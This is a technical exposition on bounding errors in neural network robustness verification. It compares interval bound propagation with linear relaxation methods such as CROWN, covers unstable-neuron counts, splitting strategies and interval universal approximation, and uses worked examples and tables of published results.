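| IBP initialisation | × 1.00 | × 0.074 | 0.074 |

The last column gives the factor by which τ falls with each extra layer. For all three normal distributions it equals √(π/n), the value that Mao and colleagues' theory gives for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width n. With the uniform distribution τ falls slightly faster, because the weights have a larger average absolute value for the same variance. Kaiming initialisation keeps the signal steady while the bounds explode, and IBP initialisation prevents this but lets the signal fade.

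Mao and colleagues measured τ and the loss computed from the IBP bounds on CNN7, using the initialisation from Shi and colleagues. As they added layers, τ fell exponentially, but the loss improved slightly. As they widened the network, τ fell polynomially and the loss hardly changed. Someone looking only at the loss would think the deeper networks had slightly better bounds.

The fading signal may also hinder training. Early in the warm-up ε is close to zero, so the network learns almost entirely from its ordinary outputs, which IBP initialisation makes small. Shi and colleagues suggest this is one reason the initialisation didn't reliably help on its own. On CIFAR-10, adding it changed the share of test images without a certificate from 69.88% to 69.60% under a short training schedule, and from 67.01% to 67.63% under a longer one. Neither change is much larger than the variation between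 repeated runs. The explanation remains uncertain because these networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard spread and should restore much of the lost signal.

Restoring the signal also widens the intervals. Even so, Shi and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation had narrower bounds early in training if they started from IBP initialisation. In the first pass through the data, the growth in width from the input to the last layer was about 100 times smaller than with standard initialisation. Within a few passes, the difference had shrunk to a factor of about 2. The rescaling argument doesn't rule out this difference, because it concerns the starting weights and the weights were already changing when Shi and colleagues took these measurements.

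### From random weights to trained ones

The theorems describe a network just before training. After the first update, the weights depend on the training data and on each other, so the averages above no longer apply. For the same architecture, τ can end up near 1 after training on IBP bounds or stay close to 0 after other kinds of training.

For one input and one output, τ is the difference between the total positive and total negative path weight, divided by the two combined. In the random case, a τ of 0.056 therefore corresponds to a split of about 53% to 47%. For training to raise τ to 0.5, paths of one sign must carry 75% of the weight, and to reach 0.9 they must carry 95%. Rescaling whole layers doesn't change τ, so training can raise it only by changing the signs of weights or their relative sizes.

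The relative effect of width and depth on looseness is less certain to hold after training. Training can change a deep network's weights differently from a wide network's, so only measurements on trained networks of different shapes can show which is harder to verify.

The results also give no estimate of how often proofs fail. An untrained classifier guesses more or less at random, so little about it is worth proving, and whether a proof succeeds for a trained classifier depends on more than τ.

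Finally, the losses calculated here belong to box bounds. Back-substitution avoids them, and it becomes loose only on regions where some neurons may switch.

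## Error added at neurons that can switch, and how it reaches the output

Back-substitution is exact for a linear network, but in the two-input example it gave an upper bound of 0 on the logit difference, whose true maximum is −1. The whole error comes from replacing the bent graph of the network's only unstable neuron, h₂, with a straight line. In a large network, thousands of neurons can each add such an error, which then passes through every later layer.

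### The gap at one neuron

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z has a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero. ReLU equals 0 at l and u at u. The lowest straight line that stays above the graph joins these two end points:

upper line = u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line of the relaxation has slope u/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1. The relaxation error is largest at z = 0, where the line has the value −lu/(u − l) and ReLU is 0, and it falls to zero at z = l and z = u. For l = −1 and u = 3, the line is 0.75z + 0.75 and the largest error is 0.75.

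The lower bound can be chosen more freely, because any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. For l = −1 and u = 3, three natural choices compare as follows.

| Lower line | Largest gap below ReLU | Where it occurs | Area between the two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | z = 3 | 6 |
| 0.75z, parallel to the upper line | 0.75 | both ends | 3 |
| z | 1 | z = −1 | 2 |

Fast-Lin, an early linear-relaxation verifier, uses the parallel line. By default, CROWN uses whichever of the lines 0 and z leaves the smaller area, which is z when u ≥ −l. Neither rule is best for every network. If the worst case for the output occurs at z = 3, the line z is exact and the line 0 is 3 too low, but at z = −1 the line 0 is exact. Newer verifiers therefore optimise α.

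The offset depends on where zero lies in the interval as well as on the interval's width. For a fixed width u − l, it is largest when zero lies in the middle, where it is a quarter of the width. The interval from −2 to 2 has an offset of 1, whereas −0.1 to 3.9 has the same width and an offset of about 0.1. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses this to choose which neuron a complete verifier should split. In its illustration, one neuron ranges from −2 to 18 and another from −4 to 4, and the proof fails at an input where the first has z = 8 and the second z = 0. The upper line is 1 too high for the first neuron and 2 too high for the second, so splitting the second removes twice as much error even though its interval is narrower.

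The gap also depends on how many inputs a neuron has. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, a preliminary preprint by a single author, studies a neuron with weights w and no bias, on a region of radius ε around a random normal input. The computed upper bound on its output is exact, because z can reach u and the upper line touches the graph there. With a parallel lower line, the lower bound is too low on average by at least

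‖w‖ · (Φ(εκ) − ½) · (εκ − 1/(εκ)).

Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is the sum of the absolute weights divided by ‖w‖. If all n weights have the same size, κ is √n. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, the error is then at least 1.2‖w‖, which is more than the typical size of z. With 9 inputs the expression is negative, so the theorem gives no information.

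### How the gaps add up at the output

With parallel lines, we can follow the error all the way through the network. Write s for the slope u/(u − l) and g for the offset −lu/(u − l). The output of an unstable neuron is then

h = sz + e, where 0 ≤ e ≤ g.

The error e depends on the input, but the verifier knows only its limits. Stable neurons fit the same form, with g = 0 and a slope of 1 if they are active or 0 if they are inactive. Substituting this expression for every neuron, layer by layer, gives

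output = a linear function of the inputs + the sum of c · e over all unstable neurons.

The number c is the neuron's back-substituted coefficient. Each path from the neuron to the output contributes the product of its weights and slopes, and c is the sum of these products with their signs kept.

For an upper bound, the verifier sets e to g wherever c is positive and to 0 wherever c is negative. For a lower bound it does the opposite. At every input, the two linear bounds therefore differ by exactly

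G = the sum of |c| · g over all unstable neurons in all layers.

The true output lies between them, so neither end of the computed range can be off by more than G (Tang's Proposition 3.1). In the example network, h₂ has c = 1 and g = 1, so G = 1. The upper bound of 0 is off by 1, while the lower bound of −5 is exact.

Contributions along different paths from the same neuron can cancel. Take a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, so that g = 0.75. Suppose one path has a weight of 2, a slope of 0.75 and a weight of −4, and another has a weight of 1, a slope of 1 and a weight of 3. Their products are −6 and 3, which sum to c = −3, so the neuron contributes 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 to G. If the absolute values of the products were added instead, it would contribute 9 × 0.75 = 6.75.

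Errors from different neurons never cancel, because the absolute value applies to each neuron's coefficient separately. In affine arithmetic terms, each unstable neuron adds a new error term. These errors all depend on the same inputs, but the verifier lets each take its worst value independently. Back-substitution therefore preserves dependence in the linear part of the calculation but not among the relaxation errors.

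A similar sum bounds the error of verifiers that don't use lines. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, enclose activation functions between two staircases. The worst-case error is proportional to the width of the steps, and the constant of proportionality is the sum of the layers' local errors, each multiplied by the weight norms of all later layers. Norms discard signs, so this estimate doesn't account even for cancellation between paths from one neuron. If those norms are large, a deeper network needs much finer steps for the theorem to guarantee a conclusive answer.

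### What extra width does

A wider layer can add more terms to G. This makes the bound looser when the errors grow faster than the true range, as they do in a random network.

In a network with one hidden layer of d neurons, independent normal weights, no biases and an input region centred at zero, every hidden neuron is unstable, with l = −u. With many inputs, u is close to the same value r for all of them, so each neuron's relaxation has a slope of about ½ and an offset of about r/2. Only the neurons with positive output weights, about half of them, add their offsets to the output's upper bound, and the sum of these offsets grows in proportion to d. The linear part grows only like √d because its positive and negative paths largely cancel.

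The true maximum also grows no faster than √d. Without the ReLUs, its average would always be below a fixed multiple of √d, though very close to it in wide layers, and the ReLUs cannot raise this average. (This follows from the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, a standard result on the maxima of normal variables, because ReLU never increases the distance between two values.) Measured in multiples of the number of inputs times ε times the two standard deviations of the weights, the averages are

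- at most √(2d/π) for the true maximum
- about d/(2π) + √(d/(2π)) for the linear relaxation with parallel lines
- d/π for IBP.

| Hidden width d | True maximum, at most | Linear relaxation | IBP | Linear bound too high by a factor of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 19.9 | 31.8 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 17.8 | 88.5 | 159 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 35.7 | 336 | 637 | 9.4 |

The advantage of linear relaxation over IBP shrinks towards a factor of 2 as the layer widens. The example is extreme because zero lies at the midpoint of every neuron's interval, where the relaxation is worst. In most regions around real images, many intervals are off-centre or do not contain zero, so the gaps are smaller.

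### What extra depth does

Depth affects the formula through the coefficients. An error from an early layer passes through every later layer, so its coefficient c involves products of more weights and slopes. This effect is easy to isolate in a case Tang examines, where every layer has d neurons, every weight equals d^(−p), all biases are zero, and IBP supplies the pre-activation bounds.

Each layer adds up d equal values and multiplies the sum by d^(−p), so it scales them by d^(1−p). After the first ReLU no value is negative, and neither is any weight. Only the first hidden layer can therefore contain unstable neurons, and the offset there is at most half of the pre-activation radius. After m layers the error is at most

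(ε/2) · d^(m(1−p)).

For p above 1, the error shrinks toward zero as layers are added. For p below 1, Tang proves that the average error over random normal inputs grows without limit if ε is larger than 1/√d. With 100 neurons per layer, each layer divides the error by 10 at p = 1.5 and multiplies it by 10 at p = 0.5. Tang calls this a "phase transition" and concludes that the approximation error can depend heavily on the size of the weights.

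But the true range changes at the same rate. All neurons in the first layer compute the same value z, and the later layers only rescale it, so the output is

d^((m−1)(1−p)) · max(0, z).

Its true range runs from 0 to u times the scale factor. The linear relaxation gets the upper end right and puts the lower end at lu/(u − l) times the same factor. The error divided by the true range is therefore

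−l/(u − l),

which doesn't contain m. For l = −1 and u = 3 the error is always a quarter of the true range, and the tightness τ is 0.8 whether the network has 2 layers or 200. The absolute error explodes or vanishes, but the relative error does neither. Tang's result thus describes bound width and does not show that deeper networks of this kind have looser bounds in the relative sense.

Bounds can get looser with depth when later layers have their own unstable neurons. For example, a block of two neurons can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) from a number x, then subtract the second from the first. This gives x, so a stack of such blocks returns its input unchanged.

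Let x range from −1 to 1. Both neurons in the first block have an offset of ½, and their errors enter the result with coefficients 1 and −1, so parallel lines give a computed range of ±1.5. The second block's pre-activation bounds have to be based on this range, which raises both offsets to 0.75 and the computed range to ±2.25. Each further block multiplies the radius by 1.5, so after eight blocks it is 25.6 instead of 1.

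All the coefficients in this network are 1 or −1, so the growth doesn't come from large weights. If each block could use the true bounds of −1 and 1, every offset would stay at ½ and the radius would rise by only ½ per block, to 5 after eight. The rest of the error comes from feedback, because loose bounds l and u produce larger gaps, which in turn loosen the next bounds. (They can also make the verifier treat stable neurons as unstable.)

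The same feedback occurs in the random network if more hidden layers follow, because the computed range of one layer sets the offsets of the next. For wide layers, each hidden layer multiplies the ratio between the computed and the true maximum by at least about 0.2√d, whatever the scale of the weights. At width d = 500, this factor is about 4.5, so after five hidden layers the linear bound is at least about 1,800 times the true maximum. Linear relaxation can therefore loosen exponentially with depth, as IBP does, when most neurons can switch.

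### When linear bounds are looser than boxes

IBP is exact on the stack of blocks at any depth. It gives each of the two neurons the interval from 0 to 1, so the difference between them is again bounded by −1 and 1. The linear relaxation does worse because its lower lines fall below zero, which a ReLU's output never does. CROWN's default rule is worse still in this example. Since u equals −l, it chooses the lower line z, and the computed radius doubles with every block.

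| Blocks | True radius | IBP | Linear, lower line 0 | Linear, parallel lines | Linear, CROWN's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25.6 | 256 |

Tang's Proposition 3.5 shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large, using the networks with equal positive weights and p below 1, on which IBP is also exact. Back-substitution that stops at a later hidden layer gives the exact minimum because it can use the box there, whose lower end is already at zero or above. Continuing to the input replaces that box with the first layer's lower line, which falls below zero, and later layers magnify the difference, so substituting further back can make a bound worse. Tang's own algorithm guards against this by computing both bounds for every neuron and keeping the better one at each end. On the stack of blocks,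 this would restore the exact range.

The problem also occurs in trained networks. CROWN often gives very loose bounds on networks trained with IBP. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) credit this observation to Zhang and colleagues and attribute the looseness to the choice of lower lines. IBP is itself a linear relaxation, with the constant 0 as the lower line of an unstable neuron and the constant u as the upper one. CROWN's upper line is never above u, so it is at least as tight as IBP's, but its lower line z falls below 0 for negative z and is looser there.

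The remedy is to use 0 as the lower line for every unstable neuron and keep the upper line unchanged. Both lines are then at least as tight as IBP's throughout the interval. Tighter lines can never give looser bounds in CROWN, so Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN with this choice is always at least as tight as IBP.

They tested the remedy on a classifier for small colour photographs, which they trained with IBP and evaluated at ε = 8/255. Full CROWN needed too much memory for this network, because it stores a matrix of coefficients between every pair of layers. They used three cheaper versions instead:

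- CROWN-IBP takes the hidden layers' bounds from IBP and uses back-substitution only for the output.
- Linear bound propagation (LBP) carries linear functions of the input forward, one layer at a time.
- CROWN-LBP takes the hidden layers' bounds from LBP and then uses back-substitution for the output.

In the table, the margin is the right class's logit minus a wrong class's logit, so a higher lower bound is better.

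| Method | Images without a certificate, CROWN's default lines | Images without a certificate, lower line 0 | Average lower bound on the margin, default lines | Average lower bound on the margin, lower line 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 70.10% | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% | −12.0 | 2.15 |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% | about −246,000 | 2.13 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% | about −152,000 | 2.15 |

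IBP uses its own constant lines throughout, so its results don't change. For the other methods, changing one line per unstable neuron removes an error of up to five orders of magnitude. These relaxation errors clearly came from lines that suited the network poorly, since the other choice of line gives the same network reasonable bounds. Lyu and colleagues explain that IBP training adjusts the weights to suit constant lines. The other methods still improve on IBP only slightly, because most neurons in this network are inactive on the whole region, and all the methods use the same exact line for those.

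On an ordinarily trained digit classifier, Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN's default lines usually gave tighter bounds than the line 0, so the line 0 is not always the better choice. Optimising each α between 0 and 1 allows either choice, or any value in between, but it takes more computation and may not find the best values.

### How much better lines can help

Better lower lines cannot remove all of the error. In the original two-input example, h₂ has a positive coefficient, so the bound on the logit difference uses only the upper line of h₂ and stays at 0 for every choice of α.

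A linear program can apply both lower lines, 0 and z, together with the upper line. For each neuron, these three lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph between l and u. The program finds the best bound that the triangles allow. In the example, this bound is still 0. At the input (0, 0), the triangle allows h₂ to equal 1, although its true value is 0.

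In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this best bound helps on trained networks. They solved the relaxed problem exactly for classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, some trained normally and some for robustness. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with existing fast verifiers and with PGD, an attack that searches for misclassified inputs by repeatedly following the network's gradient. The true robustness limit lies between what a verifier can certify and what an attack can break, and solving the relaxation exactly did not significantly narrow the gap between the two.

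Part of the gap may come from the attack, which can miss adversarial inputs. But the comparison with the fast verifiers does not depend on the attack, and it shows that, on these networks, the verifiers' shortcuts loosen the bounds little compared with the triangles themselves. Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

The convex relaxation barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU using only its own pre-activation. Some methods overcome it by modelling several neurons together. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) instead tighten the relaxation of a single neuron beyond the triangle, in a form that both fast verifiers and linear programs can use. They also point out that computing the tightest convex relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original verification problem exactly.

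Linear relaxation is still tighter than IBP despite the barrier. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of the neurons in an ordinarily trained network were unstable, yet LBP and CROWN gave bounds several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's. The random network with perfectly centred intervals, where the advantage in one hidden layer shrinks to a factor of 2, is therefore a poor guide to this advantage after training. The error depends on the size of each unstable neuron's gap and its coefficient, as well as on how many neurons are unstable.

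## How many neurons are unstable, and how loose bounds inflate the count

Some of the neurons that a verifier treats as unstable are not truly unstable, meaning they never switch between active and inactive. The verifier has only the computed bounds l and u, so it has to treat a neuron as unstable whenever l < 0 < u. With loose bounds, a neuron that is always active or always inactive can also meet this condition.

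Loose bounds can only inflate the count, because sound bounds always count a neuron as unstable if its pre-activation can change sign. The true count is hard to find because each pre-activation is the output of a smaller network, and deciding whether it can change sign is itself a verification problem.

### How lost dependence turns into relaxation error

Take one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons that both compute x + 2. Their pre-activations range from 1 to 3, so both are always active. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5:

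z = (x + 2) − (x + 2) + 0.5.

The true value of z is always 0.5. IBP treats the two neurons as independent and gives a lower bound of 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5 and an upper bound of 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

So far, all of the error comes from lost dependence. But the interval now contains zero, so a verifier that uses these bounds replaces the ReLU with two lines. The upper line is 0.625(z + 1.5). At z = 0.5 it equals 1.25, while the neuron's real output is 0.5.

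Back-substitution can't fix this once the lines are drawn. CROWN-IBP, for example, keeps the IBP interval for z. On the way back to the input, the two copies of x cancel and the verifier recovers z = 0.5 exactly. But it then puts this value into a line drawn for the interval from −1.5 to 2.5, so the bound is still 1.25. If it had used back-substitution for the hidden neuron first, l and u would both have been 0.5 and it wouldn't have needed a line.

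The error can spread to the next layer. Suppose a neuron there takes this one's output and subtracts 1. Its true pre-activation is −0.5, so it is always inactive. But with CROWN's default lower line, the computed interval runs from −0.5 to 0.25, so this neuron also appears unstable and adds its own relaxation error.

These errors grow in later layers because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's. In the first layer, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently, so the intervals are exact and every neuron that appears unstable really is. The intervals can first become too wide in the second layer, where they are computed as if the first-layer neurons varied independently, even though those neurons share inputs. The third layer's bounds are then computed from intervals that are already too wide, and possibly from linear relaxations of neurons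 that never switch between active and inactive.

### Measured overcounts by layer

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured the overcount on handwritten-digit classifiers. Each network has two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The researchers trained the networks on perturbed images found by an attack, a method called adversarial training. They also pushed many weights to zero and removed ReLUs that rarely changed state across the training images.

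They compared three ways of computing the pre-activation bounds. Naive intervals are the same as IBP. Improved intervals multiply the weights of successive layers wherever the neuron in between is always active, so they would cancel x in the example above and return 0.5. At all other neurons they use ordinary intervals. The third set comes from linear programs, which a complete verifier solves for each neuron.

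The table shows the average number of unstable neurons per test image.

| ε | Layer 1, all methods | Layer 2, linear programs | Layer 2, naive intervals | Layer 3, linear programs | Layer 3, improved intervals | Layer 3, naive intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.1 | 185.3 | 188.4 | 31.7 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| 0.2 | 17.5 | 143.0 | 143.0 | 37.9 | 48.9 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 36.8 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 40.7 | 46.0 | 48.3 |

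The three methods agree in the first layer, as expected. In the second layer, naive intervals overcount by at most 1.7% and improved intervals by at most 0.4%. In the third layer at ε = 0.1, naive intervals give more than twice as many unstable neurons as the linear programs. Because the third layer is small, the overcount for the whole network is only about 15%.

Xiao and colleagues summarise the third-layer overcount as 128.5% for naive intervals and less than 36.8% for improved ones, but these figures come from different networks. On the network in the table, the overcounts at ε = 0.1 are 120.5% and 36.8%. On a second network, which they trained to have fewer unstable neurons, they are 128.5% and 29.4%. Naive intervals add only about 19 neurons on the second network, compared with 38 on the first, but the percentage is higher because the second network has fewer unstable neurons.

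Even the linear programs may overcount unstable neurons, because they also relax those in earlier layers. The true overcount may therefore be larger than these percentages.

Xiao and colleagues trained a separate network for each ε, so the rows don't show what happens when ε grows on a fixed network. On a fixed network, a larger region contains the smaller one, so the number of truly unstable neurons cannot fall. Across their digit networks, the total falls from 278 at ε = 0.1 to 161 at ε = 0.3, while on CIFAR-10 it rises from 360 at ε = 2/255 to 666 at ε = 8/255.

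### Unstable neurons by training method

Networks with certified training are sometimes said to have about 1% unstable neurons. The figure comes from *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), which compared three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, using IBP bounds and averaging over all layers and test images.

| Training method | Always active | Always inactive | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
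| IBP | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

The 1% therefore applies to IBP training. SABR, Müller and colleagues' certified training method, computes interval bounds for only a small box inside the perturbation region, and its network has about three times as many unstable neurons as the IBP-trained one.

The 65.5% for adversarial training is probably inflated, since IBP bounds are much looser on such networks. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training could raise the tightness τ to 0.98 on a small CIFAR-10 network. COLT and IBP-R, two certified training methods that tighten the bounds much less than IBP training does, still gave networks an order of magnitude tighter than a PGD-trained one. The IBP count should therefore be close to the true count for many IBP-trained networks, but it may include many neurons that never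 switch for a PGD-trained network.

Bounds from linear programs give a lower share, though on an easier dataset. Xiao and colleagues counted an average of 1,518 unstable neurons per image, over 100 images at ε = 0.1, in a digit classifier that had only been adversarially trained. That is about 32% of its roughly 4,800 ReLUs. Müller and colleagues used a different dataset, network and region, so we can't tell from the gap between 32% and 65.5% how much of the higher figure is due to loose bounds.

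Ordinary training leaves even more neurons unstable. Lyu and colleagues reported a share above 95% for an ordinarily trained network. *CTBENCH* (2024), a later benchmark of certified training methods, also finds that adversarial training leaves a much smaller share of neurons unstable than ordinary training does. Certified training reduces the share further, even though many certified training methods never use an attack.

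The share of unstable neurons also changes during training. According to Shi and colleagues, almost all neurons are unstable at the start of IBP training, and most later become always active or always inactive. They classify neurons using IBP bounds, which are extremely loose in a network with random weights, so many of the neurons counted as unstable early on may actually be stable. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) describes one way training can raise the number. As the network divides its input space into more linear regions, more neurons can switch between active and inactive near a training image.

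### What each extra unstable neuron can cost

A complete verifier that splits neurons may have to consider up to 2^U cases for U unstable neurons. Ten unstable neurons mean up to 1,024 cases, and thirty mean up to about a billion. Every neuron that only appears unstable doubles this maximum. In the third layer of the digit network at ε = 0.1, the 38 neurons that naive intervals add to the unstable count would multiply the maximum by about 270 billion.

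Splitting such a neuron achieves little in itself, because one of its two cases contains no inputs. In the example with x + 2, the inactive case would require 0.5 ≤ 0. The verifier still has to prove that this case is empty, and if its bounds are too loose to show this, it may keep splitting within that case.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a network with four hidden neurons. Under fast linear bounds, all four appear unstable, which allows 16 cases. Linear programming then tightens one neuron's interval from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9], so that neuron is always active and 8 cases remain. Another neuron's interval shrinks from [−0.42, 0.16] to [−0.3, 0.09]. That neuron still counts as unstable, but its relaxation error is smaller. The verifier next splits a third neuron and proves the property for all cases where it is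 inactive, leaving 4 cases.

The verifier VeriStable repeats the tightening during the search. Each split restricts the inputs, so a neuron that switches somewhere in the full region may not switch in the part that remains. Tightening every neuron's bounds would take too long, so VeriStable starts with neurons with a bound close to zero, since a small improvement may make them stable.

An earlier verifier without this tightening step solved 4 of 51 hard problems on digit classifiers, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. VeriStable solved about 12 times as many. Duong and colleagues also added parallel search and restarts, so the tightening accounts for only part of the gain.

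Most verifiers compute the hidden bounds once and keep them throughout the search, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). Updating all these bounds after every split takes a lot of computation because hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable, the paper reports a time of 10 seconds per subproblem.

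Zhou and colleagues use a faster update. The verifier already has linear bounds on every neuron in terms of the inputs, so a split such as z ≤ 0 gives a linear condition on the inputs. They use this condition to shrink the input box and then re-evaluate the stored linear bounds over it, which takes 0.3 seconds on the same network. Their slower variant applies the condition directly to each neuron's bounds.

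In some instances their methods reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, which is good evidence that loose bounds on hidden neurons cause extra splitting. Tighter bounds remove apparent instability and also shrink the relaxation errors of neurons that remain unstable, and this result doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

### Why the count is an imperfect guide to difficulty

The limit of 2^U is usually far above the work a verifier does. At ε = 0.1, the digit network in the table of overcounts has an average of 278 unstable neurons per image, and 2²⁷⁸ has 84 digits. Yet the verifier spent an average of only 6.43 seconds solving each image, excluding setup time.

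One reason is that many combinations of states never occur. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches at no more than one point. Ten unstable neurons therefore divide the input interval into at most 11 pieces, so at most 11 of the 1,024 combinations can occur. A verifier can also stop splitting a case as soon as the bound for that case proves the property, even if hundreds of its neurons are still unstable.

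Comparisons between Xiao and colleagues' networks show how loosely the count and the solving time are related.

| Network | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.1, training that favours small weights | 505.3 | 21.99 s |
| The same with very small weights removed | 502.7 | 11.71 s |
| The same with rarely switching ReLUs also removed | 278.2 | 6.43 s |
| Digits, ε = 0.3, all three techniques | 160.9 | 11.80 s |
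| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, also trained for fewer unstable neurons | 54.2 | 22.33 s |

Removing very small weights barely changed the number of unstable neurons but nearly halved the solving time, because the linear programs then had fewer variables. The digit network for ε = 0.3 has 42% fewer unstable neurons than the one for ε = 0.1 but takes almost twice as long. The CIFAR-10 network has the fewest unstable neurons and is the slowest. The average times include images on which the verifier reached its 120-second limit, and the networks differ in other ways, so we can't isolate a cause by comparing them. Xiao and colleagues report a strong correlation between the number of unstable neurons and the solving time, but they also found slow cases with few unstable neurons and couldn't explain them.

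The size of each neuron's error also affects how loose the output bounds are. With parallel lines, ten neurons with bounds −0.01 and 1.99 and a back-substituted coefficient of 1 add about 0.1 in total to the gap between the output bounds. A single neuron with bounds −1 and 1 and the same coefficient adds 0.5. If its coefficient were 0, it would add nothing but still count as unstable.

Methods for choosing which neuron to split provide a more direct test because they can start from the same network and the same unstable neurons. Li and colleagues built a splitting rule into α,β-CROWN. It compares errors at the input where a proof fails by multiplying the size of each neuron's coefficient by the height of its upper line above the ReLU at that input. The rule ignores errors from lower lines because α,β-CROWN can already reduce these by adjusting the slopes.

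The table compares this rule with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates the average improvement from a split across the whole region, and with FSB, a slower rule that tries out candidate splits before choosing one.

| Network | Mean branches, BaBSR | Mean branches, Li and colleagues | Mean branches, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
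| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |

On the Deep network, the new rule reduced the mean number of branches by a factor of about 200 compared with BaBSR by choosing different neurons to branch on. The initial number of unstable neurons was the same. A few hard problems account for most of this difference, since the median was 1 for BaBSR and 0 for the new rule. On the Wide network, the new rule had a lower median (4, compared with 5) but a higher mean, because it needed many more branches on a few problems.

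Li and colleagues also changed each part of the score separately. When they replaced the back-substituted coefficient with the gradient of the actual network, the mean on the Deep network rose from 8 to about 311,000. A neuron that is inactive at the chosen input has a gradient of zero, even if its relaxation error affects the bound. Measuring the error at the centre of the region instead of at the point of failure had a smaller effect, raising the mean from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one.

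FSB's lower means suggest that a neuron's error and coefficient still leave out something important. One likely omission is that splitting a neuron, which restricts it to a single state, can tighten the bounds of many others.

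## What no network can avoid under a given relaxation

Many networks can compute the same function, and some are much easier to bound than others, as the eight-layer rotation network and its one-layer equivalent show. A loose bound on one network therefore doesn't rule out exact bounds on another that computes the same function. If no network computing the function has exact bounds under a given relaxation, neither training nor redesign can remove the error completely, and exact bounds require a tighter relaxation or splitting into cases.

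### Nearly exact IBP bounds are always possible

Take a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP bounds the sum between −1 and 2 because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. The nested version never combines two intervals, so IBP gives the exact range, 0 to 1.

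Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give a similar pair of networks for this ramp, with IBP ranges of 0 to 1.5 and 0 to 1 for x between 0 and 1. They then prove that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network such that, on every input box in the set, each end of the IBP range lies within δ of the corresponding end of the true range of f.

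The proof cuts the graph of f horizontally into slices of height δ/2. Each slice is a function that is 0 where f lies below the slice, δ/2 where f lies above it, and follows f in between. The slices and the minimum of f add up to f. IBP loses almost no precision when it adds them, even though they all depend on the same inputs. Every slice is lowest where f is lowest and highest where f is highest, so the worst cases that IBP combines occur together.

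The network computes each slice by adding up bumps on a grid over the inputs. Each bump equals 1 on a box of grid cells and falls to 0 before the next grid points, and a final clip keeps the sum from exceeding 1. IBP is exact for a slice wherever f stays clearly above or below it. Only slices near the two ends of the true range can add error, at most two per end, and each adds at most δ/2.

Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³, five slices and δ = 1.6. For x between −1 and 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, and IBP bounds the network's output between −2 and 1.2. The IBP range leaves out some values of f because the network only approximates f, but it is still sound for the network.

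If an accurate classifier is robust on a set of regions, and its logit differences are at least m below zero on all of them, then choosing δ smaller than m gives another network that has nearly the same outputs and that IBP can certify on every region. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

Being too small may be hard to fix, though, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a 28 × 28 image, splitting each pixel's range in two already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits.

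Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, and examine whether a better construction could avoid the exponential complexity. They start with the seemingly easier task of estimating, to within δ, the smallest and largest output of a network whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. If δ is ½ or more, answering ½ for both is always accurate enough. For any smaller δ, they prove that the task is NP-hard and coNP-hard.

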